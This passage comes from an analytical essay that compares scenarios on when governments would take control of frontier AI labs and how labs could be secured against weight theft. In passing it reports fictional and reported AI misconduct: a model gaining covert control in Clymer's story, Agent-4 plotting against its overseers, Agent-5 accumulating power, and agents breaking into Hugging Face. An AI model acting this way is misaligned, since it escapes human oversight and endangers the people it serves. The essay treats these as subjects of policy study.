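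By the end of 2026 in his story, AI agents competently handle coding tasks that take several days. Employees at the leading companies are frightened and expect AGI within two years. The government realises that AI will be decisive for national power and "locks down" the companies, imposing extreme oversight that borders on nationalisation. From 2027, AI agents make up most of a company's effective workforce, and AGI arrives by the end of that year.

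He says more about clearances, which he expects researchers to need, than about any other individual security measure. He advises readers who want to work inside to avoid drugs, debt, shady company and unnecessary foreign contacts. He also thinks outsiders will have almost no influence on the research once the government is in charge, because secrecy will widen the gap between what the public knows and what the company knows. In the comments on the post, he adds that companies will have to stop offering dangerous models for download.

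His timing is less settled than the story suggests. The story puts the lockdown in late 2026, but he later writes that the government will probably nationalise or oversee the companies "starting around AGI", which on his calendar is about a year later, at the end of 2027. He warns that nationalising after AGI could lead to bad decisions in the confusion, and only the earlier date would leave a year to settle down first.

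Progress continues at a similar pace after the lockdown, which Jurkovic attributes to the race with other nuclear-armed states. A race gives officials a reason to hurry, but it doesn't explain how researchers would keep up their speed while they wait for clearances and learn to work in silos. The AI workforce of 2027 could make up for the lost speed, much as automated research partly offsets the loss of uncleared staff in *AI 2027*. But Jurkovic's lockdown begins when people still do most of the work, so one would expect it to delay progress by at least a few months.

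One commenter doubted that the government would want to lock down the labs if doing so slowed them more than it increased their lead. Jurkovic replied that the government would be very willing to do so once AI became a major national security matter and this had been convincingly demonstrated or was at least common knowledge.

He never says whether the lockdown keeps thieves out. His list of things humanity needs to survive and didn't have in 2024 includes cybersecurity that can keep out states, and he complains that the companies' requirements for SL4 and SL5 were vague enough to let them cut corners. He predicted that there would be strong political will to lock down the labs at some point in 2025 or 2026, and that if nobody had a good plan ready, officials would use a bad one written by people without the right expertise.

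He particularly fears that nationalisation would push out the safety researchers. OpenBrain makes that mistake in *AI 2027* and has to reverse it in the slowdown ending. Clearances determine who may work on a model, and people chosen for their discretion may not be the ones who would notice a problem with it.

In a February 2026 note, Jurkovic moved his median date for AGI to the end of 2029, because AI's abilities in 2025 had fallen somewhat short of his predictions and had smaller effects than he expected. In November he moved it back to around the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. His main reason was a report on Anthropic by METR, an independent research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* in The Indian Express, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9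 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with human researchers still in control.

Neither note changes the part of the story about the government. In a later post, Jurkovic says he wants AI development to slow down or pause within six to twelve months, and he advises most people to seek this from the companies or the state of California. He recommends lobbying the federal government only if there is an incident about ten times as severe as the one at Hugging Face, the AI hosting company that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026. Slowing a lab down is a different policy from guarding it, but Jurkovic now seems to think that Washington would act only after a large disaster, whereas in his story it acts because it sees how powerful AI is becoming.

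### A view from Canada

The Ottawa workshop also considered who should control the companies. Cass-Beggs and da Mota treat its scenarios as "what if" questions and don't claim that any is likely. They combined five speeds of AI progress, high or low human control over the AI, and three numbers of leading developers, which gives thirty futures. They picked five that raised neglected security problems, deliberately favouring extreme ones.

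One of these, called "Hypercompetition", has several controllable superintelligences in 2030. It comes about partly because well-resourced rivals could easily steal model weights and other design information, including the methods for keeping an AI under control. Nobody was confident enough in their lead to attack the others first. The scenario has two versions, depending on who owns the AIs.

In the private version, five companies (two American, two Chinese and one from another country) each have an AI, controlled by a chief executive and a few close colleagues. Governments either left the companies alone or tried and failed to take control of them, and the companies now influence or control those governments. In the state version, the US and China have each merged their competing companies under the executive branch, working through the military. The two governments might settle into a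 stable standoff, but there is a much greater risk of catastrophic war.

Theft helps to create the rivalry in both versions. Cass-Beggs and da Mota don't suggest that state ownership would have prevented the theft. Their main reason for wanting public control is that AI companies could build superintelligence and take control of the government, so they advise governments to bring the companies under democratic state control before that can happen. Aschenbrenner shares that worry, but he considers espionage reason enough for government control.

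Better security at American labs also poses a danger to countries outside the race. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list weak cybersecurity among the factors that keep many developers close together, and strong security and forced mergers among those that let one pull ahead. If a single project gets far enough ahead, the few people who control it could impose their rule on everyone else, perhaps permanently. The measures Aschenbrenner wants to protect an American lead would make this more likely. He would presumably answer that a Chinese lead is worse, and leaked weights can also reach governments that are neither friendly nor democratic.

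Cass-Beggs and da Mota want stronger checks inside companies and governments, and doubt that even long-established democracies have strong enough ones. They suggest that the safest arrangement might be an international body whose members include rival military powers, so that each could retaliate if another tried to take the AI for itself. Such a body would have to admit people from states that American clearances are supposed to exclude. Its security could still keep out criminals and non-member countries, but members couldn't keep the AI's secrets from one another.

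The workshop took place eight days before the publication of *AI 2027*, so its participants can't have been reacting to the finished scenario. The 2026 report does cite it, along with Aschenbrenner and Clymer. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it highly unrealistic that people could control a superintelligence on such a short timetable, but they include the possibility because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it. Their list of possible responses covers treaties, incident monitoring, whistleblower protection and emergency plans, but not guarding model weights inside a lab, perhaps because Canada has little say over how American and Chinese labs do that.

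### How far the state goes

Ranked by the government's power over the lab, the stories run as follows.

| Scenario | Degree of state involvement | When | What becomes of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota, private version | None, or a failed attempt at control | By 2030 | Rivals steal weights, and companies come to dominate governments |
| Clymer | Voluntary cooperation | As December 2025 approaches | The model gains covert control from inside |
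| Jurkovic | Binding oversight, close to direct management | Late 2026 | He doesn't say, and lists state-proof security as missing |
| Zweibelson | Direct management after a seizure | 2027 | China reaches AGI that year, partly through theft |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota, state version | Direct management after a merger | By 2030 | Rivals steal weights, and two state projects face each other |

The scenarios that give the state the most power contain the least detail about security. Clymer names the agencies that help guard the weights, though the government in his scenario has the weakest role of any that acts at all. Jurkovic's detail on security extends only to clearances. Zweibelson and the Canadian report focus on who commands the AI, and a government takeover prevents no thefts in either. Their scenarios give some reasons a state might want to own a lab, but they are poor evidence that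 it would guard one better.

In these scenarios, the government either helps the labs or takes them over. None describes the gradual tightening of a contract that takes up most of *AI 2027*. A contract lets officials demand clearances or closed connections without first winning a lawsuit, and lets a company agree to each demand before it knows what the next one will be.

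## What moves governments from indifference to control

In most of the scenarios, the government mostly ignores AI labs at first and later takes some control over them. It does so because officials see that a model can do something dangerous, a rival state steals a model or seems about to, AI visibly speeds up AI research, companies spend too little on security, or a leak makes the company itself look like the danger. The same cause can lead to quite different degrees of control in different scenarios.

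| Cause | Who relies on it | What the government does |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Aschenbrenner, Jurkovic, Zweibelson, *AI 2027* | Adds contract terms in *AI 2027*; locks down, merges or seizes the labs in the others |
| Theft by a rival | Aschenbrenner, *AI 2027* | Puts state personnel in the company in *AI 2027*; may start the national project for Aschenbrenner |
| Faster AI research | *AI 2027* | Orders fewer internet connections and wiretaps staff |
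| Too little spending on security | Aschenbrenner | Nothing, until another cause joins it |
| Leak or scandal | *AI 2027* | Takes a share in running the company |

### A capability that frightens officials

The February 2027 briefing in *AI 2027* is the clearest case of a dangerous capability prompting government action on its own. Officials have seen that Agent-2 hacks almost as well as the best people, but nobody has noticed a theft yet, and the model has only tripled the speed of research. The President adds security requirements to the defence contract and puts off anything larger. Aschenbrenner expects a frightening demonstration to help bring about a national project. Jurkovic depicts officials locking down the companies once they grasp what AI means for national power. In Zweibelson's story, an announcement of AGI leads to new rules and then, within about a year, to seizure.

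The difference probably comes from who sees the evidence. OpenBrain briefs a few officials in private and decides what to show them, and the President takes advice from technology industry leaders. Aschenbrenner imagines a shock like the first weeks of Covid, which nobody in Washington could ignore. Jurkovic also makes action depend on a convincing demonstration or common knowledge. If they are right, a private briefing should move a government less than public alarm does. But a lab that finds a dangerous ability may well keep the model to itself, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2, and the public would then not be alarmed.

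A dangerous AI capability is also useful to a military. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the Department of Defense regards Agent-2's hacking ability as a critical advantage in cyberwarfare. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) don't expect the major powers to stop voluntarily when a model turns out to be good at hacking, because militaries want that ability. Officials who see a model as a weapon will want to guard it and use it, so a frightening capability tends to lead to rules about who can access the model, and much less often to limits on how fast the company can build the next one.

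### Theft that somebody notices

In *AI 2027*, officials conclude after the theft that the new contract terms weren't enough. Within days, military and intelligence personnel join OpenBrain's security team, a step the briefing hadn't prompted.

Theft from an AI lab moves a government from indifference to control only if the government knows about it. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that by 2027 Chinese intelligence has had access to OpenBrain for years, has kept up with its algorithmic secrets and has sometimes stolen code, because these thefts are easier than stealing the weights and much harder to detect. The White House acts only when a monitoring program detects an unusual transfer and company leaders report it. If the thieves had fooled the monitor, or if executives had kept quiet to protect a funding round, the government would have carried on as before. Dean's panel estimated a slightly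 less than even chance that Washington would learn of such a theft within a month.

A government that waits for a theft will therefore tend to react to stolen weights and miss stolen methods, although Aschenbrenner thinks the methods need protecting first. He says the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs might set off the national project, and spies take methods, but someone would have to catch them. In *AI 2027*, officials find the last spy in August, six months after they started tightening security, and only by wiretapping the staff.

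Fear of a theft that hasn't happened has weaker effects. It leads OpenBrain's executives to improve the company's security in 2026, though no official has asked them to. In Clymer's story, it brings in the NSA and Cyber Command, but only to help.

### Research that speeds up

A jump in the speed of research shows officials how soon much stronger AI will arrive, which a test of a model's current abilities does not. In *AI 2027*, officials can dismiss a doubling or tripling of research speed, but not the 25-fold speedup of August 2027. The White House then wiretaps the company's staff, its harshest measure against them, although no new theft has prompted it.

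The faster research that alarms officials also makes control less disruptive. OpenBrain loses little when it sidelines its uncleared staff in May 2027, because AI does so much of the work. This effect may be the best reason to expect governments to intervene late. Jurkovic's lockdown comes earlier, at the end of 2026, and so disrupts research more.

But the speed of AI progress is hard to see from outside a company, because it shows up in experiments on the company's own computers and the public gets only the models the company chooses to release. In *AI 2027*, the people who notice are in the silo or in regular contact with it. Congress has no one in the silo and does nothing about OpenBrain until newspaper reports prompt it to act.

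### Companies that won't pay

Aschenbrenner argues that no lab will slow itself down for security that mostly benefits the country. This explains why labs stay exposed, but not why a government would step in one year and not the year before, because labs' incentive to invest in security was as weak in 2024 as it would be in 2027. Underinvestment makes thefts likely, and the thefts, or the fear of them, push officials to act.

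A company's willingness to protect itself may still decide what form the intervention takes. Briefings and visiting experts would be enough for a company that would secure itself properly once warned, but officials need binding rules if it would rather keep its speed and hope for the best. OpenBrain looks more like the second sort of company, since it closed its fast outside connections only after the theft.

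The defence contract in *AI 2027* doesn't fit the problem Aschenbrenner describes very well, though. A shared rule would stop careful labs from falling behind careless ones, but a contract binds only the company that signs it. OpenBrain carries most of the burden, which it can manage because it is ahead of its American rivals and has more computing power. A company with a smaller lead would have a strong reason not to sign.

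### A company that looks like the danger

The first four causes all concern keeping something valuable away from outsiders. But when the memo about Agent-4 reaches the *New York Times* in October 2027, the public asks whether OpenBrain should have built the model at all. The White House responds by creating the Oversight Committee, which gives officials their first formal share in decisions about the model itself in the story.

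Earlier controls made this scandal worse. OpenBrain had pushed out its AI safety sympathisers to prevent leaks, but an insider talked anyway. Because so few people had known anything, Americans first heard of Agent-4 as a secret that had got out of control. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots, which had been trying to influence American opinion for years, added to the anger, and a fifth of Americans named AI as the country's most important problem. The White House then told the public that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government had now supplied the oversight it needed, though fifty officials had already been in the silo since January.

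*AI 2027* gives public anger a larger role in bringing about government control than any of the other texts. Aschenbrenner also dislikes the idea of a chief executive commanding superintelligence, but he expects fear of China to make the government take control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to put the companies under democratic control before any company can seize power, but don't describe what would persuade a government to do it. Yet scandals have often led governments to regulate industries, and one could do the same for AI without an intelligence explosion.

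### The same story without the theft

Several causes build up together in *AI 2027*, so the order of events can't show how much each one contributes. By August, officials know about the theft, have seen Agent-3 and fear that China will overtake them. One way to separate the causes is to remove the theft and work out how the rest of the scenario would unfold under its own assumptions.

If China never got Agent-2 in *AI 2027*, the President would add security terms to OpenBrain's contract in February and do nothing more. No soldiers or intelligence officers would join the security team, the US wouldn't attack DeepCent's computers in retaliation, and neither country would move forces around Taiwan. OpenBrain would probably keep its fast outside connections for some time.

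The clearances in May might survive the change. Officials want them because staff can pass on secrets by word of mouth, even if no one has stolen a file. But officials would probably feel less hurried, and a two-month deadline might become six months.

It is harder to judge whether the government would have acted as it did in August without the theft. OpenBrain's research would run just as fast, so its speed would still shock officials. But China would be further behind. DeepCent trails OpenBrain by about six months in mid-2026, and Kokotajlo and colleagues put the gap at two months after DeepCent has put the stolen model to work. They don't say how large the gap would have been without the theft. If the US had a longer lead and there had been no theft, a White House lawyer would find it much harder to defend wiretapping a company's employees.

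The October leak would happen anyway, because it comes from Agent-4's behaviour and one insider's conscience. The White House would still have a contract to amend and would still want a committee, but the argument inside the committee would change. Those who want to keep using Agent-4 rely heavily on DeepCent being only two months behind, and they win by 6 votes to 4. With a more comfortable lead, two members could have switched sides and reversed the result.

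On this reading, the theft explains the state personnel on site and part of the surveillance, but not the government's share in running the company. The theft also makes OpenBrain harder to slow down, because officials who fear China are less willing to use their power over OpenBrain's AI, even though that fear gives them more power over its staff.

Without theft, Aschenbrenner's forecast would change less, since a frightening demonstration could still start the government project. In Zweibelson's story, the Supreme Court upholds government control because AGI itself is dangerous, so the legal argument would still hold without theft, though China might not have its own AGI so soon.

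### What holds governments back

Officials in *AI 2027* hesitate partly because they need OpenBrain. Industry leaders advising the President tell him that nationalising it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". In October the White House considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea because employees protest, and it can hardly do without them. The company is also officials' main source of information about itself. When the President wonders in August whether the AIs are really on America's side, OpenBrain assures him that it has tested them extensively and that they are fully obedient, and he has no independent tester of comparable skill to ask.

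The race with China is a reason for any measure that keeps secrets from Beijing and against any measure that slows research. In August 2027 American diplomats consider an arms control treaty, since large data centres are hard to hide and the nuclear treaties are a starting point. But officials prefer to lengthen the American lead, and Chinese approaches come to nothing. In the race ending, China offers large concessions in November in return for a pause, and most of the American public favours talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while winning, and he agrees with them.

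Aschenbrenner favors a government project partly because he thinks only a government could order a pause of some months at the dangerous moment. The government in *AI 2027* acquires much of the power he had in mind but, in the race ending, uses it to go faster.

Disbelief is another obstacle. In May 2027 most academics, politicians and officials still underestimate how fast AI is moving, partly because few have seen the newest models and partly because superintelligence sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain well why experience doesn't correct this. The AI agents of 2026 would have sounded like science fiction in 2022, as the chatbots of 2022 would have in 2012, but people get used to each advance so quickly that it doesn't make the next one seem more likely. Even in August, when the mood in the silo is grimmest, only a very small group of officials has to plan for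 an AI that escapes human control, and they consider it improbable.

Failed warnings add to the disbelief. In the race ending, a few people notice that Agent-5 is collecting power. Others stop listening because they remember warnings of AI bioweapons, floods of disinformation and stock market crashes, none of which came.

Aschenbrenner expects disbelief to collapse all at once, as it did with Covid in March 2020, so he forecasts large and abrupt government control. In *AI 2027*, disbelief fades over a year and control grows through incremental changes. How a government would behave depends a good deal on which is right, but Aschenbrenner offers little evidence beyond the Covid comparison, and *AI 2027* offers little beyond a set of wargames.

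### What the wargames can test

On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project says major government intervention is unlikely before somebody builds an automated research engineer, an AI that can do the coding and experimental work of a lab's human engineers. The team also doubts that any company's security will soon be good enough to stop China. In its timeline, it expects major governments to consider extreme moves after April 2027.

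That view fits the points about cost and disbelief. Until AI does an engineer's whole job, officials can think of it as a helpful tool, and controls that remove people from the lab remain expensive. The view fits the plot of AI 2027 slightly less well, because OpenBrain gets its superhuman coder in March 2027, a month after state personnel join the security team. Perhaps its writers don't count that as major intervention, or perhaps it takes a theft to bring intervention forward. Jurkovic's late-2026 lockdown is certainly major, and it comes while people still do most of the research. So even writers who have worked together disagree by several months about when a government would act.

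The AI Futures Project has run its tabletop exercise more than 30 times. Each session lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players, who have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The project describes the results only in general terms. Most games end with superintelligence. Sometimes governments are "asleep at the wheel" and leave the leading company in charge. Cyberattacks always occur, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games end in a world war. The page does not report how often players running the American government took control of the company, or how much control they took.

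Such a count could show only so much in any case, because every game starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has already stolen it. The team chose that moment because it is the last one in their scenario that feels to them at all like a robust prediction. The players who act as the government therefore begin with a dangerous capability, a known theft and visibly faster research. Their choices may help show what a frightened government does next, but the scenario has already fixed what frightened it.

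RAND's exercises depict White House deliberation more realistically than most wargames do, but they too begin with the emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario about a robot insurgency. The players sit as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the President. Every game in the series gives them an acute crisis that is also a sign of progress towards transformative AI. Someone plays the National Security Advisor and leads the discussion, and the players work out what the crisis means and choose among options that their staffs have prepared.

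A more useful experiment would vary the opening. Some groups would learn of a theft, others would get only a briefing on the model's abilities, and others would read a newspaper story about a disloyal AI. Even 30 games would leave few for each opening, and people who volunteer for a wargame about AGI already take it more seriously than most cabinet officials do. Officials' disbelief would be especially hard to reproduce because the players have agreed to accept the premise.

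### Whether the warning helps to cause the race

Some of Aschenbrenner's critics say his essays make the future he describes more likely. One of them argued this in July 2024 using an idea from international relations. An issue is "securitised" when someone with authority declares it a threat to survival and the relevant audience agrees, which lets governments take measures that people would normally reject. The size of the harm doesn't by itself decide whether an issue is securitised. Nobody would expect a country to bomb a coal plant just over the border because its air pollution killed ten people a year, but if a missile from over the border killed five, bombing the launch site would be a serious option.

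The critic draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied ten dangers that people had tried to present as threats to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons, ozone depletion and climate change. Joint action tended to fail when governments came to see the danger as a matter of national survival, as with international control of atomic energy in the 1940s. Efforts to protect the ozone layer did much better. The critic counts 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity" in *Situational Awareness*, and finds that it calls a race with China an existential threat more often than it does AI.

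This objection implies that whether a stolen model leads to government control depends on how the President interprets the theft. A President who believes in a race for superintelligence may see it as the opening move of a war, while another might see an expensive case of industrial espionage and leave it to the prosecutors. The critic also thinks that a country convinced it must be supreme will race even without a serious rival, and that a pause will then look like surrender.

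Aschenbrenner says he is forecasting what will happen, whether or not anyone likes it. This is a weak defense, because an accurate forecast can still help bring about what it predicts. A better reply to the objection that such essays encourage a race is that the spies would exist without them. Prosecutors had already charged a Google employee with stealing AI code, and a lab that ignored theft to avoid encouraging a race would still lose its models. But the objection is really to the step from guarding the labs to winning the race, and a writer can recommend the first without the second.

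Hendrycks and colleagues treat AI as a matter of national security throughout, but they reject an American Manhattan Project. As they describe the plan, Washington would use the Defense Production Act to send chips to a desert compound staffed by top researchers, a large fraction of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. Satellites would easily find the compound, and China would attack the project before the US could gain a monopoly on power or lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already restrains both sides, and call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Under it, any state that tries to race to dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt by hacking or, as a last resort, by striking its data centres.

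National security arguments don't always lead to a government project. It's less clear that they lead to anything safer, since the alternative Hendrycks and colleagues propose rests on countries threatening to sabotage each other's computers. That alternative also fits poorly with the security measures in the other texts. If Chinese hackers can't get into a lab, they can't easily sabotage it, and if both countries had such a lab, the deterrent would depend on missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues do want labs to protect their model weights, but mainly from terrorists and other rogue actors, which requires less protection than Aschenbrenner has in mind.

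*AI 2027* partly supports the critic's view. Its officials see AI mostly as a contest with China, spend a year guarding OpenBrain against Chinese spies, and in one ending vote to keep using an AI that is plotting against them. Kokotajlo and colleagues prefer the slowdown ending, but a busy official might remember only that China stole the model.

Nobody has good evidence on how much influence Aschenbrenner's essays had. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already suggested a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. The essays came out some months earlier, but a commission whose job is to look for Chinese threats could have reached that idea on its own. The critique seems more persuasive about the kind of control a government would choose than about why a government would react to theft at all.

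### If AGI takes longer

Trent Kannegieter raises a different objection in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), published in the American law and national security publication Lawfare. He thinks Aschenbrenner's date of 2027 is too early and that false urgency is dangerous. If leaders believe a contest for survival will end within three years, they can justify nearly anything, including taking over the labs, excluding foreign researchers and banning some large models. He compares this with the red scares and the domino theory, which helped draw the US into Vietnam. He also points out that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund built on the same thesis.

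His technical case has held up unevenly. He argued that language models can't reason, and one of his examples was ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model then scored 43 per cent and people averaged 84. In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 per cent. He also cited a survey in which AI researchers estimated that AI research would not have an even chance of being automated until about 2060, though he mentioned doubts about who had answered it. His view of the date has held up better, since Kokotajlo's team has since stressed that its median estimates were later than 2027.

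A delay in AGI would affect the five causes differently. Theft and dangerous hacking ability don't require AGI, so they could push a government toward control even if AGI were decades away. Accelerating research could shock a government only once AI can do most of a researcher's job. A delay would also give officials more time to get used to the idea of AGI, but more warnings could prove wrong in that time, so disbelief might shrink or grow.

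How a government prepares also matters. Measures adopted years early, as Aschenbrenner wants, are wasteful if the predicted date is badly wrong. The contract in *AI 2027* changes only in response to events, so a delay in the events also delays the expense, but in the story this approach fails to prevent the theft of Agent-2. Kannegieter recommends telling the officials who decide when to act about the known technical obstacles, which would at least let them notice when an obstacle disappears.

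### Texts that share a source

Several writers expect the government to step in, but their forecasts are not fully independent evidence. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both worked at OpenAI, Aschenbrenner on the team that studied how to control superintelligence and Kokotajlo on governance and scenario planning. *AI 2027* also links to Aschenbrenner's "Lock Down the Labs" chapter in the passage that introduces the silo and its Chinese spies.

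The other scenarios have ties to the same group of people. The AI Futures Project credits Jurkovic as a co-author of its AI timelines forecast. It offers $2,500 for good alternative scenarios and names Clymer's story as an example that would meet its standard. It also thanks Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, where Clymer works, among others, for reviewing *AI 2027*. Zweibelson borrows from Aschenbrenner. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, another scenario set in 2027, came out of work with the project in a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Kokotajlo and Lifland helped to shape it.

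The project looked for disagreement. Hundreds of people reviewed drafts, and those it thanks include Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about current AI. It also pays at least $250 to anyone who changes its mind on an important forecast. But reviewers don't necessarily agree with the result, which is still a single story.

Two former OpenAI employees are good witnesses to how casually a lab treated its secrets in 2024 because they worked there, but that experience doesn't help them predict what a President will do. The AI Futures Project's short biographies of the four people who wrote the content of *AI 2027* mention forecasting, AI safety research, policy advocacy and chips, but no job in government. Aschenbrenner says he has never worked on the classified side. The texts also disagree most about what the government will do, with one writer expecting a joint venture, another a lockdown and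 a third a string of contract amendments, which suggests that each was guessing.

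## Whether such security could be built in the time the scenarios allow

The scenarios disagree about how long it would take to secure a lab against a determined state. Aschenbrenner thinks protecting the weights needs years of preparation, while Dean estimates that a top-priority American effort could get from WSL3 to WSL5 in about 12 months. Neither worked from an engineering plan, but since 2025 a group of security engineers has been working out what a lab would have to build and in what order. Other writers have asked practitioners about the obstacles.

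### What has to start years ahead

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group, began work in March 2025. About 100 engineers and security specialists from AI labs, government and data-centre companies take part. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, dated March 2026 and published in May, covers only the measures that a lab must plan years in advance. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. (On the project's web page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the target is three to six months.)

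Much of the gap between Aschenbrenner and Dean comes from the difference between preparing security measures and activating them. A lab that already had the right buildings, chips and vetted staff might need less than Dean's 12 months, while one with none of these would spend most of that time waiting for construction and chips.

The task force puts buildings, chips and vetting first. Any room with a network path to the protected model must meet an adapted version of the US rules for SCIFs. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken enclosure, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Shielding blocks radio signals, and separate power equipment hides the computers' activity from anyone monitoring the power line. Racks holding the most sensitive machines must weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billionfold drop in power. Builders should install as much of this protection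 as they can during construction.

Chips are harder to change. In an ordinary AI server, the main processor can usually read what the AI chips are working on, so a hacker who controls the server can get at the weights. The task force wants chips that stop the server from reading their memory, encrypt all data they send each other, run only approved code and detect tampering. Chip makers need years to develop these features and have to include them before finalising a design, so a lab that asks too late must wait for a later generation. Nvidia's Blackwell chips offer some of this protection, but it depends on the server's processor, and chip makers' security claims generally exclude physical attacks. A lab could avoid part of the wait by running only fixed blocks of code that it has checked for leaks, though this may complicate its work.

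Vetting has to start early because a lab must set up an organisation that can do it. The task force sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the government's, and investigators interview people at the top two levels and their references. Only staff at the highest level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and they must always go in pairs. The task force considers this the closest a private company can get to a government clearance, but doubts that it's enough.

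It predicts that labs may need the government's help with vetting, through classified contracts, shared intelligence or a new law. The government could also supply network encryption devices certified by the NSA and access to trusted chip factories, which private companies can't normally get.

OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA contributed to the draft, although the task force notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. The draft is a first version of a design that nobody has yet built. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres with the leading labs. The task force's founders set it up to make labs start early, so they have some reason to stress long lead times. Their point about chips doesn't depend on their judgement, though, because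 no one can add a circuit to a chip after it is made.

### A national sprint

Sella Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a government programme that would do this preparation in two to three years. Nevo led RAND's 2024 report on weights. He would have the White House coordinate work in five areas:

- Software. The NSA and other agencies would teach labs to audit their code, which can run to billions of lines, and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA would develop tools for rewriting insecure programs and proving mathematically that they behave as intended.
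- Hardware. The government would share tamper-proofing methods that it has so far kept to itself, fund more secure chips, and trace where every component of an AI data centre comes from.
- People. Agencies would design screening that is thorough without slowing hiring too much. This might need exceptions to employment law, for which Nevo finds a precedent in the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.
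- Buildings. After a feasibility study, the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would set up small pilot sites, then lead the construction of full-size ones. The government would own these, and they would cost tens of billions of dollars.
- Operations. Every quarter the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems as a foreign state would, by hacking, breaking in and deceiving staff. Intelligence agencies would also warn companies about threats.

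Nevo writes that if national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the US would still be years from managing it. This is the informed judgement of one expert who is arguing for a programme, and he gives no dates for the individual items. Like the task force, he wants the US to have SL5 ready without imposing it yet, which partly answers the complaint that security slows research.

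The pilot sites could be the most important part of his plan if time is short. They would run finished models but not train new ones, and in an emergency could house a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain could have moved Agent-2 to such a site, had one existed, when it found that the model might be able to escape. But it would have had to give up running thousands of copies across its data centres, which was why it wanted Agent-2.

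### Parts, people and places

For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the American firm Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including lab researchers, former intelligence officers and data-centre builders. They also toured a data centre with former special forces soldiers. One security expert who often works with the labs told them that SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years, with massive investment, and that SL5 would almost certainly need new data centres. Several other specialists agreed that new data centres would be needed. The Harrises also know of teams studying whether an existing data centre could be upgraded, which have tentatively concluded that it could not. Building a new one can take well over a year.

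A new building would still contain foreign parts. Harris and Harris report that most transformer substations in the US contain Chinese components, and that some data-centre parts have no supplier outside China. They worry about a small chip on each server's main board that monitors temperature and power. The chip has privileged access to the rest of the machine and works even when the server is off, and one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 per cent of them. Moving this manufacturing to the US or its allies would take years. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, said in her 2025 talk *Security* that there is no time to do this, and that labs will need other safeguards to make up for parts they can't trust. A sprint of one or two years would therefore carry some risk of sabotage through its own equipment.

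Many of the people who do the research are foreign too. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of his lab's researchers were born abroad, and that a fairly high share were Chinese nationals. Nearly half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Harris and Harris were told that Chinese intelligence pressures Chinese researchers abroad through relatives at home. They still want the government to find a way to clear foreign researchers, perhaps by expanding a programme that lets US national laboratories employ them.

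Another option is to exclude non-citizens, and the US government seems to have tried something like it in 2026. The Department of Commerce reportedly told Anthropic to cut off non-US citizens from its two most advanced models. The Business Standard opinion column *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* called the order impossible to carry out, because many of the people working on those models were not citizens. The government relaxed it after negotiations. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain can exclude non-citizens because AI does most of its research by then.

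Research culture affects how well any security measure works, and changing it can't be scheduled like construction. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two weaknesses that together would have let someone reach the company's most valuable weights and take them out unnoticed. He said managers had known about both weaknesses for months without fixing them. Thiergart expects the strict silos of government secrecy to reduce AI companies' productivity by a prohibitive amount. Staff who feel that loss every day will look for ways around the rules.

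Harris and Harris would put a secure project far from any city, where spies would have nowhere to hide. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that if top engineers were asked to live in rural North Dakota, they would join a startup instead. Thiergart agrees that few of them want to move to the desert. Harris and Harris think many would go anyway, because they see the work as a calling. The task force avoids the problem by letting staff work from specially built offices in cities such as San Francisco, over encrypted links to the data centre.

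A remote site would also need its own electricity. Harris and Harris estimate that a large gas-fired power station takes five to seven years to set up, or just over two if the government removed permit and supply delays. Gas turbines could be faster, as xAI showed at its Memphis data centre, but the main suppliers had sold out.

A lab might also need more than one secure site. A special forces veteran judged that an attack costing under $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre, and the centre's security manager thought repairs would take at least six months. A lab that lost its only secure site would have to stop work or move its model weights somewhere less safe.

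These interviews are better evidence about construction than about espionage. Most of the sources are anonymous, much of the detail is blacked out, and the estimate for SL4 comes from one person. Harris and Harris also argue for aggressive operations against Chinese AI projects, so they have reason to emphasize the danger. But companies that build data centres know how long construction takes, and the task force's engineers similarly concluded that buildings and chips need to be planned early.

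### Weeks, months or years

The times below are rough inferences from these works. They assume that the government treats the job as urgent.

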